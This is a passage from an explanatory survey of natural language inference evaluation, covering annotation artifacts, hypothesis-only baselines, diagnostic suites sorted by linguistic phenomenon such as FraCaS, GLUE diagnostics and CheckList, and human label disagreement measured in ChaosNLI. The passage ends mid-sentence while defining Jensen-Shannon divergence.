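The pronoun result has other possible explanations. Even the model trained on the pronoun set scored at chance, but it had fewer than 3,000 training pairs, compared with over 120,000 for paraphrase or semantic roles. The items also require knowledge of the world. A model might correctly narrow "it" to the bee or the flower and still choose the wrong one because it hasn't learned which of them wants pollen.

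### Missing abilities and unfamiliar text

A change in the type of text could also explain part of the poor transfer. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, whereas the semantic-role set includes sentences about tax and advertising revenue. The semantic-role hypotheses come from templates, which produce odd sentences such as "The asking caused a change in the IRS". In the paraphrase set, 23% of the sampled hypotheses were ungrammatical, and White and colleagues thought the sentences contained language a model would rarely have seen. A model could fail on these sentences even if it handled the same phenomenon well in captions.

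Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, avoided this problem by making small changes to SNLI's own sentences. They looked for pairs with a general word in one sentence and a more specific word in the other, and swapped the two words. For example, the premise that a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge entails the hypothesis that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. Swapping "bridge" and "footbridge" changes the label to neutral, because not every bridge is a footbridge. The researchers checked the new labels by hand.

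The tests used three neural networks already trained on SNLI: ESIM, a simpler design called DAM, and a conditional encoder, which reads the premise and then reads the hypothesis in light of it.

| Test items | ESIM | DAM | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI development set | 88.2% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| Selected pairs before the swap | 89.8% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| All pairs after the swap | 64.8% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
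| Swapped pairs whose correct label changed | 31.5% | 50.9% | 27.1% |

All three models did much worse after the swap, although the vocabulary and sentence structures still came from SNLI. On pairs whose correct label had changed, ESIM scored slightly below chance. The models often gave the label that had been correct before the swap. That label was still correct for opposites such as "sunrise" and "sunset", because a contradiction remains a contradiction in either order, and ESIM's accuracy on these pairs fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%.

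ESIM was the most accurate of the three models on SNLI, but DAM did better on the swapped pairs, so ranking the two by SNLI accuracy gives the wrong order for this ability. DAM also did better when Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the premise and hypothesis were identical except for the two related words. On swapped pairs with a changed label, DAM scored 78.3% and ESIM 55.1%.

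The original pairs came from SNLI's training set, so the models had already seen them. Memorization probably raised the scores before the swap and may have made the models more likely to repeat old labels. But unfamiliar text cannot explain these failures, so the low transfer scores White and colleagues reported may well reflect missing abilities too.

### Clues in the hypothesis

The averaging argument assumes that a correct answer on a negation item is at least some evidence that the model understands negation. Annotation artifacts weaken that assumption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict NLI labels from single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, without the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MNLI's matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half.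 Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The clues came from how crowd workers wrote their sentences. To write something definitely true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose, which made "tall", "sad" and "because" signs of a neutral label. For a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, since sleeping rules out most activities in a photograph. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

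A hypothesis's length also helped to identify its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had at least nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers had apparently written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

SNLI's instructions to workers may have encouraged these habits. They used the premise about two dogs running through a field as an example. The words "animals" and "outdoors", from the example's entailed hypothesis, became common in entailed hypotheses throughout the dataset, and added purposes, such as catching a stick, became common in neutral ones.

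Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had labeled incorrectly. DIIN, the best of three full NLI models they tested, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the matched half of MNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

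DIIN's score on the hard SNLI items is still well above chance, so the model must have used the premise for many of them. The score may even understate its ability, because the clues in hard items tend to point to the wrong label. For instance, if "no" usually indicates contradiction, most hard items with "no" will be entailed or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues noted that removing the easy items from a dataset could create new artifacts in this way.

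*HypoNLI* (2020) reports the same weakness in three pretrained models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which were all vulnerable to items where clues in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label.

### Artifacts in recast data

Sorting items by phenomenon does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets, including White and colleagues' three. It beat the majority-label baseline on six of the ten. The largest gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against a baseline of 34.3%.

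On the semantic-role set, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, while White and colleagues' model had scored only 80.6% with both sentences. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the event in the premise. Most people would guess that the hypothesis "The judge was aware of the dismissing" was true without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge of the world could count as understanding language, though it is not what NLI is meant to test. They are more worried about models that learn accidental statistical patterns.

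The paraphrase set had weaker clues, where a model given only the hypothesis scored 61.1% against a baseline of 57.5%. Some clues came from automatic replacements that produced nonsense, such as "That is the way the system creations". A model can reject a sentence like that because it is ungrammatical, without knowing whether the two words are synonyms. Poliak later warned in a survey that this limits what the set can show about paraphrase.

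The pronoun set was the only one on which the hypothesis-only model did no better than the baseline. This is surprising, because each hypothesis in that set repeats the whole premise apart from the pronoun.

Poliak and colleagues recommend reporting a hypothesis-only score for every new NLI dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) argues that this score should also replace the majority-label baseline. In its experiment, the pretrained model ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from accidental patterns.

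That conclusion is too strong for a model that reads both sentences, since it might get the same items right by comparing them. A hypothesis-only score measures how much of a test a model could pass without the premise. It takes a further experiment, such as the comparison of easy and hard items, to find out how much of a particular model's score came from the hypothesis alone.

### NLI data written by language models

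Dataset builders can now ask a language model to write hypotheses, which is cheaper than paying crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this also gets rid of the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which gave about 134,000 training pairs per model.

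The machine-written datasets had much stronger artifacts than SNLI. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, predicted their labels with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on an SNLI sample of the same size. A much simpler classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset using only ten words. With ten words from SNLI, it barely beat the majority-label baseline.

Repetition explains much of this. To contradict a caption, GPT-4 often wrote that the people in it were swimming in a pool, a phrase that appears more than 10,000 times in its training pairs. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as freely. In GPT-4's data, 92% of hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions, so a classifier could label most of them correctly without seeing the premise.

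The labels were mostly correct. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. Checking labels one at a time would therefore not have revealed the problem, since "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about two women hiking.

Human and machine writers left some of the same clues. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's data, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. All three language models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately left their output unfiltered. Most builders of machine-written datasets filter or check the text first, which may remove some of the repetition.

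## The proposed alternative: test suites sorted by linguistic phenomenon

Critics of the single score want researchers to test models on diagnostic suites and report a phenomenon profile, which gives a model's score on each linguistic phenomenon separately. Some suites contain items written by hand or adapted from natural sentences. Others contain items converted from existing annotations or generated by rule. These last two methods produce far more items but give less control over their quality.

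### Problems written by linguists

The FraCaS suite came out of a European project on computational semantics that ran from December 1993 to January 1996. Linguists wrote its 346 problems, which are much like exercises in a semantics textbook. Each has one or more premises and a question, usually with the answer yes, no or don't know. In one problem, the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time", and the question is whether no delegate finished the report. The answer is don't know, because somebody may have finished it late. In a companion problem, some delegates finished a survey on time, and it follows that some delegates finished the survey. A program that always assumes a sentence stays true when "on time" is removed gets the survey problem right and the report problem wrong.

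In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney turned the questions into statements so that researchers could use the problems as NLI items. He counted 180 problems with the answer "yes", 94 with "don't know" and 31 with "no". The answers to the other 41 include "Yes, on one reading".

The project published no test results, and the first appeared more than ten years later. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, tested a program called NatLog, which searches for a series of small edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis. It predicts how each edit affects the truth of the sentence and combines these predictions into an answer. Their test left out 12 defective problems and the 151 others with several premises.

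| FraCaS section | All problems | Problems tested | NatLog's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | 44 | 84.1% |
| Plurals | 33 | 24 | 41.7% |
| Anaphora (pronouns and similar expressions) | 28 | 6 | 50.0% |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 55 | 25 | 28.0% |
| Adjectives | 23 | 15 | 60.0% |
| Comparatives | 31 | 16 | 68.8% |
| Temporal reference | 75 | 36 | 61.1% |
| Verbs | 8 | 8 | 62.5% |
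| Attitudes (such as belief) | 13 | 9 | 55.6% |
| Total | 346 | 183 | 59.6% |

A program that always answered yes would have scored 55.7% on the same problems, so NatLog's total looks poor. But the total includes problems on ellipsis, which MacCartney and Manning had not tried to handle. On quantifiers, adjectives and comparatives, which they had designed it for, NatLog scored 76% overall. From the results, they also found that NatLog treated "former" like any other adjective and deleted it, so it wrongly inferred that every former student was a student.

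Some sections are too small for reliable scores. NatLog got three of the six anaphora problems right, and one more correct answer would have raised its score there by 17 percentage points.

### A contrast set with "every" and "some"

The delegate problems form a contrast set, a small group of nearly identical items with different correct answers. Another simple set replaces "dog" with the more specific "poodle".

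If every dog barked, then every poodle barked, because all poodles are dogs. The reverse does not follow, because all the poodles could have barked while a terrier stayed quiet.

With "some", the inference goes in the opposite direction. If some poodle barked, then some dog barked, because every poodle is a dog. But if some dog barked, it doesn't follow that some poodle did, because the dog may have been a terrier.

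Semanticists call this property monotonicity. MacCartney and Manning write x ⊑ y if the meaning of x is contained in that of y, as with poodle ⊑ dog. Between sentences, ⊑ means entailment. If f is a sentence with a gap, such as "Some … barked", then

f is upward monotone if x ⊑ y always gives f(x) ⊑ f(y);

f is downward monotone if x ⊑ y always gives f(y) ⊑ f(x).

"Some … barked" is upward monotone, and "Every … barked" is downward monotone. The table shows how four wrong strategies would do on the set:

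| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Entailment if most words match | Entailment if the hypothesis has the more general noun | Entailment if the hypothesis has the more specific noun | Always neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog barked. | Every poodle barked. | Entailment | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Every poodle barked. | Every dog barked. | Neutral | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
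| Some dog barked. | Some poodle barked. | Neutral | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Some poodle barked. | Some dog barked. | Entailment | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

All four strategies score 50%, but each fails on a different pair of items, so the errors show which strategy a model used. A model could easily learn from SNLI's annotation artifacts to look for the more general noun.

No single word in the hypothesis predicts the label, since "every", "some", "dog" and "poodle" each occur once with each label, but the whole hypothesis does, because each one occurs only once. A builder can start to fix this by adding the premise "Every animal barked", which entails "Every dog barked". That hypothesis then appears with two different labels, so a model needs the premise to choose between them.

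Further items can detect subtler mistakes. "Every" reverses the direction for the noun but not for the verb, so "Every dog barked" entails "Every dog made a noise". A model that accepts more specific words anywhere after "every" will get this wrong. Two reversals cancel out, so "No meal without wine is complete" entails "No meal without a drink is complete", because "no" and "without" each reverse the direction. A model that reverses the direction only once, however many negative words there are, will get this item wrong.

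### Natural sentences with expert tags

For GLUE's diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues started with a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS. They looked for sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could adapt to show each phenomenon. They edited each one into two similar versions and labelled the pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not entail the first. The tags for this pair are quantifiers and double negation.

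The set has about 1,100 items and 33 detailed tags under four headings:

- lexical semantics, which covers word meanings, names and negating prefixes such as "un-";
- predicate-argument structure, which covers who did what to whom, as well as pronouns and omitted words;
- logic, which covers negation, conditionals, numbers, time and monotonicity;
- knowledge, which covers common sense and facts about the world.

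Of the items, 42% are entailed, 35% neutral and 23% contradictory. Because of this imbalance, Wang and colleagues replaced accuracy with R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient for three labels:

R₃ = (cn − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(n² − Σ pₖ²)(n² − Σ tₖ²)].

Here n is the number of items, c is the number of correct answers, pₖ is how often the model gives label k, and tₖ is how often k is the gold label. A model that assigns the same mix of labels at random would be expected to get Σ pₖtₖ / n answers correct, so the numerator measures how far the model beats such guessing. R₃ is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for random ones. A program that always answers "entailment" would have 42% accuracy on the full set, and more on any phenomenon where most items are entailed. Its R₃ is 0 by convention in every case, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

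Six researchers in the field labelled 100 of the items and averaged 0.80, while the best early model scored 0.28. Wang and colleagues also checked for annotation artifacts by training classifiers on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% accuracy on the diagnostic set, close to chance, so the artifacts of SNLI and MNLI help little there. The diagnostic set could have artifacts of its own.

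The table gives R₃, multiplied by 100, for three networks trained on MNLI. All three use attention, a mechanism that compares the words of the two sentences directly. Two of them also use ready-made word representations, either from a translation program (CoVe) or from a language model (ELMo).

| Phenomenon | Attention only | Attention and CoVe | Attention and ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 25 | 24 | 28 |
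| Universal quantifiers, such as "all" | 50 | 77 | 85 |
| Negating prefixes and similar forms | 47 | 50 | 20 |
| Double negation | 21 | 1 | 42 |
| Pronouns and other coreference | 38 | 18 | 33 |
| Restrictivity (whether a modifier narrows the meaning) | −8 | −1 | −26 |
| Downward monotone contexts | −3 | 12 | −3 |

The network with attention only and the one with CoVe are almost tied overall, but differ by 27 points on universal quantifiers and by 20 on double negation. Looking at individual answers, Wang and colleagues found that models with attention often treated a more general word, or a deleted word, as a sign of entailment even in downward monotone contexts. This strategy would fail on both of the dog and poodle pairs that use "every". High scores on universal quantifiers can also be misleading, because a model can often find the answer from a word such as "all" alone.

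Some categories probably contain very few items. Several quite different models got exactly −15 on restrictivity, and several got exactly 12 on downward monotone contexts, which would be unlikely with hundreds of items.

Wang and colleagues offered the set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". Because they had picked the items by hand, and NLI has no natural distribution of inputs for a test to match, they did not expect the results to reflect how well a model would work in an application. They also advised against comparing scores between categories. The table supports the claim that ELMo helped with double negation, but not that double negation is harder for models than universal quantifiers, since the items may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

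### Recast annotations

Recasting makes much larger suites possible. After White and colleagues had recast three collections, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, recast 13 datasets covering seven phenomena. The result, the Diverse NLI Collection, has about 570,000 pairs. The seven phenomena are:

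- whether an event happened;
- what kind of thing a name refers to;
- how people, places and organisations are related;
- which person a gendered pronoun refers to;
- whether a sentence contains a pun;
- whether a review is positive;
- how a verb and the grammar around it affect what follows.

The method is simplest for events. Earlier annotators had marked whether each event in a sentence took place. Poliak and colleagues took the sentence as the premise and wrote two hypotheses from a template. For the premise "I'll need to ponder", these are "The pondering happened" and "The pondering did not happen". The hypothesis that matches the earlier annotation is labelled as entailed.

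Verbs provide subtler cases. "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that Jo ate, but "Jo didn't remember to eat" implies that she did not. Both sentences use the same verb, so a model has to take account of the grammar that follows it.

Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent, a neural network that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, on MNLI, where it reached 70.2% accuracy on the matched half. They tested it on each recast dataset before and after further training on that dataset. They also gave a version of the network only the hypotheses.

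| Recast data | Majority label | MNLI training only | MNLI, then further training | Same training, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50.0% | 53.0% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Events | 50.0% | 54.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% |
| Relations | 59.5% | 66.8% | 76.1% | 69.9% |
| Puns | 50.0% | 56.0% | 92.5% | 60.4% |
| Sentiment | 50.0% | 56.5% | 83.5% | 49.3% |
| Verbs (VerbCorner) | 50.0% | 45.3% | 88.5% | 76.8% |
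| Verbs (MegaVeridicality) | 66.7% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Verbs (VerbNet) | 53.7% | 45.7% | 78.1% | 68.3% |

The gendered pronoun set had only 464 pairs, too few for further training. Trained only on MNLI, InferSent scored 50.7% on it, about the same as guessing.

MNLI accuracy did not guarantee good results on the recast data. On all three verb datasets, the network did worse than a program that always gave the more common label. Poliak and colleagues suggested that MNLI might not test the abilities these datasets target. But the low scores could also come from the unfamiliar sentences that the templates produce. The large gains from further training could come from learning either the phenomenon or the template.

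The score for names is almost uninformative, because the network did nearly as well without the premise. "Hong Kong", for example, appears 130 times in the training data and is always a location. Names make up 56% of the collection, so a single accuracy figure over all the pairs would mostly reflect this weak test.

### Pairs generated by rule

Dataset builders can also write rules that produce new pairs and their labels. In 2020, Poliak listed datasets for 17 phenomena, including prepositions and presupposition, and many of these datasets were built at least partly automatically. For some, a program generates the pairs and crowd workers label them. For others, such as the "semantic fragments" of Richardson and colleagues, a hand-written grammar generates both pairs and labels.

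In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) took 100 items from the matched half of MNLI's development set that a strong model by Nie and Bansal had got wrong, and sorted them by probable cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13% and missing world knowledge for 12%. They found no clear cause for 26%. They then wrote rules to generate large tests for six of the weaknesses they had identified.

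Two of the suites test abilities that a model needs: understanding antonyms and reasoning about numbers. For antonyms, a program replaces a word with its opposite, and the original and altered sentences form a contradictory pair. For numbers, the program starts with a sentence from an algebra problem, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Changing 350 to "less than 750" gives an entailed hypothesis. Swapping the premise and hypothesis gives a neutral pair, because somebody with less than 750 pounds need not have 350. To make a contradiction, the program either changes the number without adding "less than" or "more than", or adds one of these phrases without changing the number.

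Three more tests add a distraction to existing MNLI items. Adding "and true is true" to a premise or hypothesis doesn't change its meaning, so the label should stay the same. The word overlap test adds this phrase to the hypothesis, and the length test adds it to the premise five times. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. The sixth test introduces a spelling error into the hypothesis, such as "teh" for "the".

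Naik and colleagues ran these tests on four sentence encoders and two simple baselines, a one-layer BiLSTM network and a bag-of-words model that ignores word order. Except for the scores on numbers, all scores below are from the matched half of MNLI or tests derived from it. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
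| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

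Every model did worse on every stress test than on MNLI. Nie and Bansal's model had the highest MNLI score but came last on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model, because Naik and colleagues chose the tests by studying its errors. Some of the gaps are still large, such as on spelling errors, where it trailed Chen and colleagues' model by 17 points after leading it by half a point on MNLI.

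Imperfect labels explain only part of the losses. In samples checked by three annotators, at least two agreed with the automatic label for 86% of antonym pairs and 91% of number pairs. All but one of the models scored below chance on antonyms, mainly because they answered "entailment" when the two sentences shared nearly all their words.

In the negation tests, the models answered "neutral" more often, apparently because the added words made the sentences less similar. Models misled by "not" should have answered "contradiction" more often, so the weakness the test found is probably not in handling negation.

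Naik and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by adding training items with "and false is not true". This raised the BiLSTM's accuracy on the negation test from 51.4% to 68.9%. But when they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", its accuracy was only 49.0%, so the network had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on.

### Several tests of each phenomenon

A low score can mean that a model cannot handle a phenomenon or that it has rarely encountered such items. A high score can come from artifacts. *CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022), a larger collection, includes a procedure for separating these explanations. It brings together datasets for 36 phenomena, with several of the datasets taken from the Diverse NLI Collection, and sorts the phenomena into eight categories: lexical, syntactic, semantic, logical, analytical, commonsense, comprehension and special. Besides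 negation and coreference, the phenomena include many that go well beyond grammar, such as spatial reasoning, social common sense and deduction from long passages.

Chen and Gao apply four kinds of test to each phenomenon:

| Test | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Test an NLI model without further training | Find out whether its existing training covers the phenomenon |
| Inoculation | Fine-tune it on 10 to 1,000 examples per label, then test again | Distinguish a gap in the training data from a weakness that a few examples cannot repair |
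| Hypothesis only | Train and test a model without the premises | Find out whether artifacts could explain a high score |
| Cross-distribution | Train on easy items and test on hard ones, and the reverse | Find out whether the model has learned a general skill |

To separate easy items from hard ones, they measure how much the text of an item helps a model find the label. They train one model, f′, on the full items, and another, f, on the labels with the text left blank. For an item with text x and correct label y, they calculate

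PVI(x → y) = log₂ f′[x](y) − log₂ f[∅](y),

where f′[x](y) and f[∅](y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label. PVI stands for pointwise V-information. If reading the text raises the probability from 50% to 100%, the item scores 1 bit. If reading the text lowers it from 50% to 25%, the item scores −1. High values mark easy items. The averages for whole phenomena ran from 1.13 for negation and conditionals to −1.57 for monotonicity, which made monotonicity the hardest of the 36 by this measure.

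In the zero-shot test, models trained on MNLI alone had negative correlations with the gold labels on most of the phenomena, although they scored about 90% accuracy on MNLI. A model that merely lacked an ability should have a correlation near zero. Negative correlations mean the answers were systematically wrong, perhaps because the models relied on shortcuts or because the datasets use their labels differently. Models trained on a mixture of four datasets, including MNLI and ANLI, had positive correlations on 28 of the 36 phenomena.

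Chen and Gao then used RoBERTa, trained on this mixture, for the inoculation and cross-distribution tests. After a small amount of further training, it reached high accuracy on about 23 phenomena but improved little on nine, including monotonicity. A hypothesis-only model also scored highly on 12 phenomena, so artifacts may explain RoBERTa's success on them.

Relational knowledge, or how people and things are connected, shows why the cross-distribution test is useful. After inoculation, RoBERTa reached 90.9% accuracy on this phenomenon. When Chen and Gao trained and tested it on items of the same difficulty, it scored 83% on easy items and 98% on hard ones. But it scored 38% when trained on easy items and tested on hard ones, and 53% in the reverse case. The model had learned something from each group of items that did not apply to the other. It generalized successfully in both directions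 on only eight of the 36 phenomena.

### Behavioural tests beyond NLI

The same approach works for programs that do tasks other than NLI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from software engineering, where developers test a program by checking what it does with chosen inputs. The paper's method, CheckList, uses a grid with abilities such as vocabulary and negation in the rows and three types of test in the columns. Developers fill each cell with examples, often generated from templates, and record how often the model fails on them.

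*Minimum functionality tests* are simple cases with a known answer. For instance, a program that rates restaurant reviews should label "The food was not good" as negative.

*Invariance tests* change the input in a way that should not affect the output. If the reviewer's name changes from Anna to Maria, the rating should stay the same. *Behavioral Testing of NLP models* (2020), a guide to the method, compares this to checking that an addition function returns the same number when it adds zero.

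*Directional expectation tests* change the input in a way that should either move the output in a known direction or leave it the same. For example, adding "The service was terrible" to a review should not make the model's rating of it more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so developers do not need a gold label for either input and can use large amounts of unlabelled text. The "true is true" stress tests work similarly, although Naik and colleagues scored them against MNLI's existing labels.

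Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList on three tasks and found serious failures in both commercial and leading research models. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model found new faults it could act on, even though the model had already been tested extensively. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults. CheckList may therefore help partly by prompting people to think of cases they would otherwise miss. A model that passes every test may still fail on cases that nobody included.

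### Suites in other languages

Most of this work has been in English. A survey by Al Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) compares 21 collections of language understanding tasks and marks only five as having a diagnostic set. Poliak notes that SuperGLUE also has one, so the count should be at least six. Two of the five are multilingual collections whose diagnostic items come from machine translation. The paper introducing one of these, XTREME, warns that the translations are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

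The Arabic collection ALUE, from 2021, has 1,147 diagnostic pairs. Its categories are close to GLUE's, but quantification has its own category. Four later Arabic collections added no new diagnostic sets. The Chinese collection CLUE has 514 pairs in nine categories, including double negation, comparatives and the time of events, and doesn't divide them further. The survey also found no standard list of the phenomena that such sets should cover, and no standard names for them.

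CLASP, a research centre in Gothenburg, hosts translations of FraCaS into several languages from a 2012 pilot project. For a newer Swedish edition, *SweFraCas 1.0*, Borin corrected machine translations by hand, and many of the corrected translations differ noticeably from the English.

Literal translation can remove the phenomenon an item is meant to test. In the English sentence "Smith represents his company", "his" can refer to Smith or to another man. Swedish uses different words for the two meanings, so a translator has to choose one, which removes the ambiguity. Good suites in other languages therefore need expert work on each item, much as the original FraCaS did.

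### What developers can do with a phenomenon profile

A developer can use a profile to identify a particular repair. MacCartney and Manning knew from NatLog's mistakes with "former" that it needed information about such adjectives and some training examples containing them. The repair would have been hard to justify from the total score. NatLog got six of the 15 adjective problems wrong, so correcting all six would have raised its adjective score by 40 percentage points but its total by only about three.

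Separate scores also help in choosing a model for a particular use. A company that handles hastily typed customer messages would have good reason to prefer Chen and colleagues' model to Nie and Bansal's, because it performs much better on text with spelling errors, even though its MNLI accuracy is slightly lower.

Developers who know how often each phenomenon occurs in their own material can also calculate a new average with those weights. Suppose that in a set of court reports, 40% of the inferences depend on word substitution, 20% on negation, 10% on quantifiers and 30% on who did what to whom. The invented Models X and Y tied at 87.0%, but if their separate scores carry over to these reports, Model X will get 66.0% right and Model Y 84.6%. That is a large assumption, and Wang and colleagues did not expect it to hold for GLUE's diagnostic set. But with only the two totals, a developer could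 not even roughly estimate the difference.

Profiles also help developers compare versions of the same model. When Wang and colleagues added ELMo to their attention network, its overall diagnostic score rose from 25 to 28, but its score on negating prefixes and similar forms fell from 47 to 20. A developer who checked only the overall score could have released the new version without noticing the drop.

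## A third view: the single correct label is itself the problem

A total score and a phenomenon profile both compare each of a model's answers with one gold label. Some researchers object that competent readers often disagree about the label, so both methods can count a reasonable answer as an error.

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the five original voters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label is entailment. When researchers later asked 100 other people, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Somebody under an open parachute will probably land safely, but the premise does not guarantee it. A model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong, even though half of those 100 people gave the same answer. Moving the item into a suite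 on word meaning would not help, because the answer would still be marked wrong in the model's profile.

The task definition allows such splits because it accepts very probable inferences, and readers differ on how probable is enough. In 2005 Annie Zaenen and colleagues asked for stricter rules about which kinds of inference count. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge inferences as people naturally do when they read. Workers on SNLI and MNLI received light instructions, much as Manning had recommended.

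### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

If disagreement came only from carelessness, more ratings would cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and the Diverse NLI Collection. Fifty people rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

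For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to some of the ratings and tested which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. The first model was a single bell curve, which assumes one true answer with noise around it. The second could combine several bell curves to represent separate groups of readers. For about 20% of the pairs, the second model included a second group with substantial weight, and the extra groups generally improved the predictions. Most of the other pairs had a single consensus, so the objection applies to a sizeable minority of items.

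Readers disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain part of the increase.

The slider is an example of graded labelling, in which annotators give a degree of likelihood instead of choosing a category. Tongfei Chen and colleagues (2020) likewise proposed replacing the three labels with a probability. A grade can record that one annotator is unsure, but averaging the grades can hide disagreement between annotators. If half of them put the slider at −50 and half at 50, the average is 0, which none of them chose.

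### ChaosNLI

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the three categories and collected many more votes. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items, including the parachute pair. It also covers 1,532 items from αNLI. To keep out careless workers, they set an entry test that about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. They also mixed in items with a near-unanimous answer and blocked workers who got too many of these wrong.

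The new majority differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates do not apply to the full datasets, because Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the original five voters agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set.

To estimate human performance, the researchers collected 100 labels for each of 200 items per source from a separate group of people. The table compares this second group's majority answers with those of RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model tested on these items.

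| Items | Labels used for scoring | Second group of people | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Original | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| SNLI | New majority | 94% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | Original | 66% | 67.4% |
| MNLI | New majority | 86% | 63.5% |

On the MNLI items, RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than people when graded against the original labels, but more than 22 points lower when graded against the new ones. The model had been trained on SNLI and MNLI, so it may have learned habits of the original annotators that the new annotators did not share.

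The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues therefore questioned whether higher accuracy on the disputed items would mean anything, and proposed testing whether models could predict how people's answers divide.

### Comparing distributions of answers

A model usually gives each label a probability, and researchers can compare these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let p be the human distribution, q the model's distribution and m their average, (p + q)/2. Then

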